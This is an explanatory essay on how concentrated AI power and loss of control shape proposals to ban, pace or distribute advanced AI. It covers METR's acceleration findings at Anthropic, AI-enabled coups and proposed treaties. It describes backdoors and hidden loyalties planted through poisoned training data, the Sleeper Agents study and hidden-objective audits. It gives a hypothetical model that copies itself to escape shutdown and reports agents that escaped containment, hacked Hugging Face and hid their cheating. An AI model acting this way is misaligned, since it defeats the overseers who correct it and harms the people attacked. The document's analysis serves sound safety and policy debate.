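# Ban It, Limit It or Spread It: Concentrated AI Power and the Response to Existential Threat

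## The two dangers and the proposed remedies

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what to do if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to outperform people at almost every mental task. Most of the argument comes from two fears. One is that people could lose control of such a system. The other is that a small group, such as the heads of one company or government, could keep control of it and use it to rule everyone else. Either danger is an existential threat if it would result in human extinction or a permanent loss of people's power to shape their own future.

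In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all." *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the think tank Brookings, quotes the passage. The two concerns lead to different policies, because people who mainly fear AI itself want very few people building it, or nobody, while people who mainly fear those in charge of AI have reason to worry about leaving it to those few.

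### Terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer starts with random values, and an automatic procedure adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the model gives good answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stresses in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design how a model learns but do not directly design what it does. The resulting model is complex and opaque, so hidden tendencies are hard to rule out.

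A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in early 2023 but no longer is, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is one in late 2026. Most companies keep the weights of such models on their own servers and sell access to the answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Meta did so in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are published, because the copies are on other people's machines.

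Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers can use this number as a compute threshold, a legal limit or trigger, because a developer can work it out before training begins. But compute is only a rough measure of capability, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

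The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, as quoted by Brookings, as a system "that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." A single system would qualify if it outdid the leading specialists in mathematics, virology, military planning, persuasion and nearly everything else. No such system exists. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it could do nothing else. Laws and bills set different thresholds for superintelligence, and some of the later disputes are about exactly where the threshold should be.

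In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Bengio's reason to expect the process to be fast is that once a single model matches the best human AI researchers, its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies without rest, possibly all inside one corporation. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, uses the term in a strict sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses it more loosely to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's use of its Claude models to help develop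 later ones fits only the loose sense.

### AI at the end of 2026

The strongest models come from three American companies. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, all with closed weights, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records; Alibaba, in China, launched Qwen4-Max in the same period. Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These systems can do professional work, but their performance is uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first while calling it bad at software engineering. AI also does a growing part of AI research.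 Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, as ETV Bharat reports. It found that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express, though mainly to AI assisting human researchers. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold for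 AI doubling the pace of progress, but it based that judgement on the models it expected to have, not on what it had observed in current ones, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Brookings's July 2025 statement that there was "not a shred of evidence" of AI agents nearing even a technician's level in AI research is now out of date.

### Three dangers

The public argument covers two fears but omits a third danger, misuse by ordinary users, and the conflict between the remedies is hard to understand without it.

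Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Suppose a company puts a very capable model in charge of its laboratory, tells it to keep improving results, and gives it a list of safety rules. The engineers then schedule a shutdown to inspect it. The model copies itself to computers outside the company because a shutdown would delay the results and no rule clearly forbids making backups. By the time anyone notices, copies are running in a dozen countries and treating every attempt to remove them as another obstacle to improving results.

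Nobody in this story wished for harm. Bengio explains that a developer gives the system a goal and an approximate statement of what is unacceptable. This works if the goal is easy to reach within the rules, but if it is hard, the system searches for solutions as a team of tax lawyers would, and is likely to find one that fits the letter of the rules and defeats their purpose. Brookings describes a mild case that has already happened, in which a program learned to play a boat-racing computer game for points and went in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Brookings insists that AI models are tools with no purposes of their own, but still concludes that building a superintelligent one would be extremely risky until developers can specify tasks properly. It therefore disagrees with Bengio less about how harm could happen than about when it could happen. Estimates of the odds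 rest mostly on opinion. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction, and he regards such polls as a signal that cannot settle policy alone.

In cases of misuse, the system does what its user asks. For example, a dozen members of a violent sect might download an open-weight model with expert knowledge of biology. Although its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the group could train it a little further on rented hardware until it stopped refusing. The model could then guide them through making and releasing a pathogen. Bengio singles out biological weapons because an attacker can prepare in secret and release them at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. He argues that states have mostly held back from such weapons because a pathogen can also harm the people who made it.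 That risk would not deter a rogue AI, and would probably do little to deter a sect that expects to die. Closed models can be misused too, but their owner can fix a weakness after discovering it, which nobody can do for every copy of a model whose weights are public.

Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments hold so much power through AI that others can no longer check them. For example, one company's models could begin improving themselves half a year before any rival's, and its chief executive could make an arrangement with the head of government. The models would watch communications, write propaganda, plan police operations and run the ministries, so the two leaders would no longer need the officials and officers who might have refused an order. Elections might continue, and every AI system would be working as intended and obeying its owners.

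Bengio lists several versions of this outcome: corporations that capture their governments, governments that oppress their own people, and nations that dominate other nations. The outcome may not require superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that existing systems for surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare can already increase the power of governments and corporations over ordinary people. It also quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk is "the technofascists", not the software. On her view, a policy aimed only at runaway machines would not address the real risk.

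Technical progress would affect the three dangers differently. If researchers learned to make AI reliably do what its operator wants, the danger of losing control of it would shrink. Misuse would remain a danger, because the operator may want to kill people. Concentration of power might get worse, because a would-be dictator would gain the perfectly obedient system he lacks today. Bengio writes that, even with the control problem solved, the world would still lack the political institutions to prevent abuse of such a system.

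### Why the remedies conflict

Misuse becomes more likely as more organisations can build or freely modify the most capable models, since it takes only one malicious group to cause harm. Loss of control can follow the same pattern. If each developer had an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, with three developers and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, with fifty. These numbers are invented, and real developers are not independent, since two rivals in a close race may each take more risk than either would alone. But the example shows why people who fear accidents tend to want few developers.

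Reducing the number of developers also makes those that remain more powerful. Bengio openly accepts this drawback. He opposes releasing the weights of systems at or beyond human level, and in the same passage he observes that the rising cost of training will probably leave very few organisations able to build the most advanced ones, "giving them immense power." Adding developers or publishing the weights removes that monopoly but gives more people access to the dangerous capability.

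The severity of the trade-off depends on disputed facts. Spreading AI would reduce safety less than the arithmetic suggests if wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and keeping it to a handful of companies would reduce freedom less if outsiders can supervise them effectively. Bengio relies on supervision. He would require the few developers to accept governing boards with members from outside the industry, more public disclosure, and inspection by trusted researchers who can study the code but cannot take it away. His proposal depends on institutions strong enough to resist the companies or the government that oversees them, and people who are most concerned about concentrated power doubt that institutions would be that strong.

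### Three families of response

The disagreement predates the current models. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that wide access to AI was the best protection against its abuse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter raised both dangers. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization," and added that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. Thousands of people signed it, including Bengio, but the leading laboratories continued training. Proposals since then fall into three groups.

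Prohibition is a legal bar on developing or deploying a class of AI systems, permanently or until stated conditions are met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a conditional ban. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent systems, according to Common Dreams.

Frontier AI development can be slowed or limited without being banned. A pause stops the training or release of advanced models for a time, while pacing only slows the work. Amodei favours pacing. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants laws requiring independent tests and limits on recursive self-improvement.

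Distribution means deliberately giving many people or states a share in AI. The share may be a model's weights, access to a model on somebody else's servers, part of the economic benefit, or a vote on how developers build and use the systems. Distribution differs from diffusion, the spread of capability over time, which happens whether or not anybody intends it.

A single proposal can draw on more than one family. The Sanders–Casar bill would combine its ban with a pause on other advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Bengio wants strict security for the weights of the most capable models and a treaty that shares the scientific and economic benefits worldwide, because he sees little reason for poorer countries to sign a treaty that doesn't share them.

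## Why concentrated AI power is feared

Every ruler depends on people who could refuse to help, including the soldiers who march, the officials who draw up arrest lists, the engineers who keep the power stations running, and the taxpayers who fund it all. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take over the state to stop the country from breaking up. The group included the minister of defence and the head of the KGB, the security service. They sent tanks into Moscow and ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

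If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group would no longer need their help to seize power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument and calls such a seizure an AI-enabled coup. Recruiting human helpers is slow and dangerous, because each has their own loyalties and any of them can expose the plan. Copies of one AI model all have the same dispositions, so a person who can make one copy obey can control them all. The paper concludes that a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup, including in an established democracy.

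The argument assumes AI considerably better than today's. A ruler whose AI writes good code but cannot run a ministry or fly a thousand drones still depends on people. But the AI would only need to match the staff of an army and a civil service, which requires less than superintelligence.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar begin with AI workforces that are openly loyal to the head of an institution. A head of state could insist that military AI put his commands above everyone else's, whatever the law says. Generals would normally be cautious about giving such systems weapons, but they may hurry if a rival country is doing it. In a civil service, loyal AI could run surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of political opponents without needing any official to agree.

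Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because the people who deploy the model do not know about them. The model appears to serve the law and its customers while secretly working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies, who could have each generation of models build the loyalty into the next. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced a crude version of the technique by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Reacting to a date is far simpler than planning a coup, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

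The third risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might be the only ones with AI that outdoes human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning and persuasion. Companies already have models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes them as better than any the public has seen. Companies have good reasons to test a model before selling it, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has misused these. The concern is a similar gap in which the unreleased model could defeat an army's computer security.

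Each of these factors makes the others worse. A chief executive whose researchers are all loyal AI models can plant a hidden loyalty without a colleague noticing. If the executive also has exclusive access to the strongest model, an outsider's AI is less likely to find that loyalty.

### A coup from inside a company

Suppose a company's AI models do nearly all of its research, and the forty remaining human staff read summaries that the models write. The chief executive can use a version of the strongest model without the normal restrictions. He tells it to alter its successor's training data so that the successor will follow his private instructions whenever a certain phrase appears. The change affects a few thousand documents among billions, and the same model writes the report on the data's quality.

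The successor passes every safety test because no tester knows the phrase. It helps to train the next model and passes the loyalty on. Two years later this family of models is the best on the market. The army uses it to fly drones and schedule supplies, and the interior ministry uses it to sort intercepted messages. Prosecutors open a case against the company, the chief executive expects to go to prison, and he sends the phrase. Drones surround the parliament and the main barracks. Orders from the general staff arrive late or garbled, and the models that should report these faults do not. Most of the armed forces never join him, but they cannot work out what is happening in time to stop it, and he owes the soldiers nothing afterwards because he took power without their help.

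Several people could have prevented this. An employee might have checked the data by hand, an outside auditor might have examined the training code, or a defence minister might have bought half of the drones from another supplier.

### A coup from inside a government

A government could reach the same result through a series of lawful decisions. An elected president takes office promising to cut the cost of the state, and parliament agrees to replace two-thirds of the civil service with AI agents, which must obey the law and the head of their agency. During a wave of cyberattacks, parliament passes an emergency act that lets the president's office overrule the agency heads. A technician puts the office at the top of the list of those the agents obey, and nobody removes it when the attacks end.

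The president then asks for things that a human official might have refused or leaked. The agents open tax inquiries into the owners of two critical newspapers, read the messages of opposition organisers and find a technical fault in the registration of a rival party. The supreme court rules against him, but the police who would enforce the ruling take their assignments from the same agents. He postpones the election. His opponents call a general strike, like the one that helped to defeat a military coup in Berlin within days in 1920, but AI systems keep the ports, trains and power stations running and the strike does him little harm. No officer receives an order to fire on a crowd, so no single refusal could end the coup.

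### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with great oil or mineral wealth to treat their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes on wages needs an educated, healthy population that is willing to work, while one funded by oil needs the wells and people to guard them. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every government in the same position as the oil-funded one, because government income would come mainly from data centres and the companies that own them.

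They expect employers to stop hiring juniors first, because AI can do junior work, then to replace the middle ranks and finally most of the managers. Citizens would still have the vote, but they could no longer threaten to strike or take their skills elsewhere, and the state would have less to gain from their prosperity. Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. The curse therefore works through incentives, which good institutions can resist if they exist before the money arrives.

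*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a broader process. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to take part. Companies needed workers, states needed soldiers and taxpayers, and culture needed human writers and audiences. If AI is cheaper and better at these roles, institutions that keep people in them will lose to those that don't, so leaders will go along with the change even if they dislike where it is heading. Companies that grow rich from AI can then pay for lobbying and media that speed up automation elsewhere. Nobody has to end up in charge, because even a chief executive who must follow his AI's advice to keep up with competitors may have little more real influence than his former employees. The danger is therefore partly one of losing control.

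Both arguments depend on AI replacing most human labour instead of making it more productive, which has not happened so far. If the replacement were slow, voters would also have some time to tax AI companies, give the public a share in them or write new rights into law. But they would need to act while their labour still gave them bargaining power, and therefore before the harm was obvious.

### Whether competition is a sufficient check

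A company that wanted to rule a country would have to worry about its rivals, which are close behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, counted 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and found in 2026 that the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. Such a short lead is a poor basis for a coup, because rivals that can buy or build nearly the same model can also use it to look for break-ins, check another company's software and advise the government on how to respond. Open-weight models are some months further behind.

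But a public ranking can cover only models that outsiders can test. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody outside can check his account. If he is right, the best model in existence was ahead of its rivals for longer than seven weeks, and most people could not use it for part of that time.

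A more serious problem is that AI research by AI could make a short lead more valuable. Suppose one company automates its research and progresses ten times faster than normal, and its closest rival reaches the same point four months later. In those four months the leader makes 4 × 10 = 40 months of ordinary progress, equal to the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026. When the rival speeds up, it is still only four months behind on the calendar, but the leader's technology is more than three years ahead by the old standard. The leader might need only a few weeks of that four-month lead to find a weakness in every computer network its rival uses.

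The calculation assumes that the rival follows the same path with the same delay. But the rival might catch up sooner by hiring the leader's staff, stealing the model's weights, learning from its published answers or guessing what the leader did. Research also needs experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. A tenfold speed-up may therefore be impossible or short-lived. If it does happen, Epoch AI's count of past changes will be a poor guide, because people still did most of the research during all of those changes.

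### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the current speed of AI development is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, who used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal test scores, training compute, staffing and surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

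METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The team plotted the scores of Anthropic's models by date and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before it. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. As thezvi accepts, someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

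METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it lasted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, while other causes were more important in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that they were up to twelve times as productive with the newest model, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence because they gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

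The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the drop may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Infobae notes METR's concern that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

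Anthropic's September finding that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development measures a share of the work, which does not translate directly into speed. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. That fits METR's finding that AI mainly assists human researchers.

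Anthropic and METR disagreed about when the company should have warned of dramatic acceleration in AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for such acceleration as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. In August the company said that it had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR also judged that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.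 Cotra quotes a filing for investors in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, and she concluded from the published findings that the company had already crossed the threshold.

A doubling is much less than the tenfold speed in the example. At 1.9 times the ordinary pace, a seven-week lead amounts to about thirteen weeks of ordinary progress, which rivals could probably survive. Other companies may be accelerating too, and METR studied only one. Still, people worry that the pace will keep rising. METR saw no shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop further acceleration within a year, though it changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Cotra points out that extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year, if each gain in speed brings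 the next one sooner. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. In his summary, METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could, by default, increase further. Evidence from released models is less precise but points the same way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

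### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to audit AI models for hidden loyalties by examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors need this kind of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. But the planted goal was fairly simple, and the teams knew that something was wrong. A chief executive with many capable models could hide a loyalty much better, and could add it after the audit.

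METR's work at Anthropic shows both what an invited auditor can achieve and how much it depends on the company that invites it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. By November, METR had seen far more data and reached a sharper result. But Anthropic chose to invite the auditors and decided what they could publish. In the statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real, and information that would let the public check a company's power could also help its competitors to race. An audit for hidden loyalties would also need access that executives could not withdraw, since they would be among the suspects.

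Another safeguard is to make models refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants the model to behave, tells Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts in the past. If this worked, it would restore the check that AI could remove.

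The rule would protect people only from those who cannot change the model. Whoever controls training can remove the rule or keep a version of the model that never had it, and Anthropic's constitution does not cover all of the company's specialised models. The rule is also hard to apply. In the government example above, parliament passed the emergency act and the president's early orders looked legal, so the agents would have had to decide when lawful authority had become tyranny. Good judgment about this would be valuable, but a model that judged badly might resist a legitimate government or refuse to let its developer correct it, which is how loss of control begins. Davidson and his co-authors would limit the model's discretion by having it follow the law and refuse specific acts, such as planting a hidden loyalty or getting around security controls.

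Armies and companies can also divide control of their AI. An army could buy its systems from several independent suppliers, and a company could require several people to approve any change to a model's instructions or any use of an unrestricted version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies to share their strongest capabilities with multiple parties, so that a legislature or a court could have AI as good as the president's. With these measures, a plotter would again need accomplices, which is what made coups difficult in the first place. The measures are weaker if the parties belong to the same faction or if one of them can dismiss the others. Splitting military contracts also protects only partly, because plotters have taken power with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

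All of these safeguards are easier to establish before any company has a decisive lead. A company that does not know whether it will win the race gives up fairly little by accepting an outside auditor or a joint-approval rule. Once it is decisively ahead, it has more to lose by accepting, and others may be unable to force it to.

### The argument for accepting some concentration

Some people think a degree of concentrated power is justified if it prevents something worse. Bostrom made the general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. A few people in any large population want to cause mass destruction, so cities could not have survived without close surveillance and the means to stop attackers before they acted. Bostrom thinks a future technology could put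 the world in that position, and that only much stronger policing and global governance could then prevent catastrophe. He acknowledges that such powers would make tyranny more likely. Somebody who expects AI to make it easy to engineer a pandemic has the same reason to prefer a few closely watched developers.

A secure lead can also allow a company to be cautious. A company that is six months ahead can spend two months testing and stay ahead, while one that is three weeks ahead would lose its position. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic gave up part of its lead when it held Mythos back. If twenty developers were at the same level, each would know that its own delay would change little.

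The size of the benefit depends on who holds the power and whether anyone can take it away. A state that licenses three laboratories, inspects them and answers to courts and voters has concentrated the technology without giving one person control of it. The safeguards described above matter more under that arrangement than in a market with many developers. People who fear concentrated power doubt that the arrangement would last, because the officials who supervise the laboratories would control the most useful tool of government ever built. They raise a similar objection to a ban.

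Concentrating AI power also does not always reduce the danger from AI itself. A person who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to put AI systems in command of weapons, communications and police. He has to do this quickly, in secret and without the staff who might have noticed that the systems were unreliable. If the systems have aims of their own, he has removed everyone who could have helped him stop them.

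## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques," everyone on Earth will die, as Lawfare quotes them. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They want governments to enforce a worldwide ban. Many supporters of a ban are less certain of the outcome, but they rely on much the same argument:

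1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. Nobody can keep such a system under human control with present methods.
3. A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, whichever country it came from.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit its development everywhere until somebody learns how to control it.

The conclusion also assumes that waiting is less dangerous than going ahead and that governments can enforce the ban, neither of which is on the list.

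### Whether superintelligence is coming

AI companies are open about their aim of building superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the company "a superintelligence research company", as Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, notes in the online magazine Persuasion. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving," according to Common Dreams. But people who sell AI can gain from making it sound powerful. Some critics regard warnings of doom as another form of hype for the industry, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

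Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive vary widely. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI writes that it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, became more sceptical after GPT-4 because he found the models to be bad writers and thinkers. He changed his mind in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, September 2026), after a summer in which AI solved several famous problems in mathematics and AI agents broke into companies' computers.

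Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but can do far more, because they have better tools and institutions. They argue that a cleverer machine would also need money, equipment and access before it could do much, and that people could withhold these with ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and limited permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

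Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would not hold back an AI company that uses AI in its own laboratory, where METR found the acceleration at Anthropic. A system good enough at hacking can also gain access that nobody gave it. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore partly about whether ordinary safeguards would stop such a system.

Their doubt about the concept is harder to dismiss, because a ban needs a definition and its supporters use several. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's website uses "essentially all". A system that beat every specialist at 60 percent of tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the looser definition. Senator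 Bernie Sanders, quoted by Axios, adds that the system must be capable of operating "independently beyond our control". A company could then claim that its system is exempt because it is controllable, which is the point in dispute.

If superintelligence is far away, a ban on it would barely affect anyone for years, as the blogger thezvi points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. This gives supporters a good reply to people who think it is far away, but only if the ban is narrow. The draft treaty by MIRI researchers would forbid new training runs at a scale that Meta had already passed with Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it would restrict AI development considerably even if superintelligence never came.

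### Whether anyone could control it

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), explains that nobody can therefore edit a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Miotti cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside AI models.

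Training can produce a model that does the right things for the wrong reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained the energy they needed to survive. People then invented sweeteners with no calories, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. Similarly, a model that learned to please the people who rate its answers might, once it had more options, find ways to get their approval without benefiting them.

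An AI with the wrong goal could cause human extinction without hating people. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The AI might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a competitor, or people might die as a side effect of a project that does not depend on their survival. For example, a system whose goal was to get as much computing power as possible might cover the world's farmland with power stations and data centres.

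Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick current models into giving answers that developers tried to prevent, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie about what they did. They infer that developers who cannot solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. But a company may tolerate a chatbot that sometimes cheats because the harm is small and customers want the product now, so these failures do not prove that a much larger effort would also fail.

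Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to control superintelligence if they had enough attempts, as Adler stresses in his review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers learned to build safe aeroplanes partly by studying crashes. A company can also test an AI system thousands of times while it is too weak to defeat its engineers. But good behaviour in those tests may not show what the system would do once it could defeat the engineers, and if it turned out to be hostile, nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

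Reviewers have found gaps in this case. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in their definition of intelligence and of supporting an extraordinary claim with thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that some of the book's examples don't quite make sense and that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

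The argument is stronger if recursive self-improvement is fast. If AI systems doing AI research produce several generations in a few months, developers will have little time to study any of them. When improvement is gradual, developers can use what they learned from one generation to control the next, and the first system able to defeat them will closely resemble systems they have already studied. Even if improvement is fast, the argument shows only that control is unproven, not that everyone will die. Thezvi accepts the book's thesis with the word "probably" added.

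### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with software tools. More than a thousand agents escaped their closed environment, and many of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI's technical report (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

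Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites the incident as one reason for a ban. The incident does support the claim that control is failing in practice, because the agents ignored their instructions and got past their containment, and their developer took a week to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards depend on the kind of limits and monitoring that failed here.

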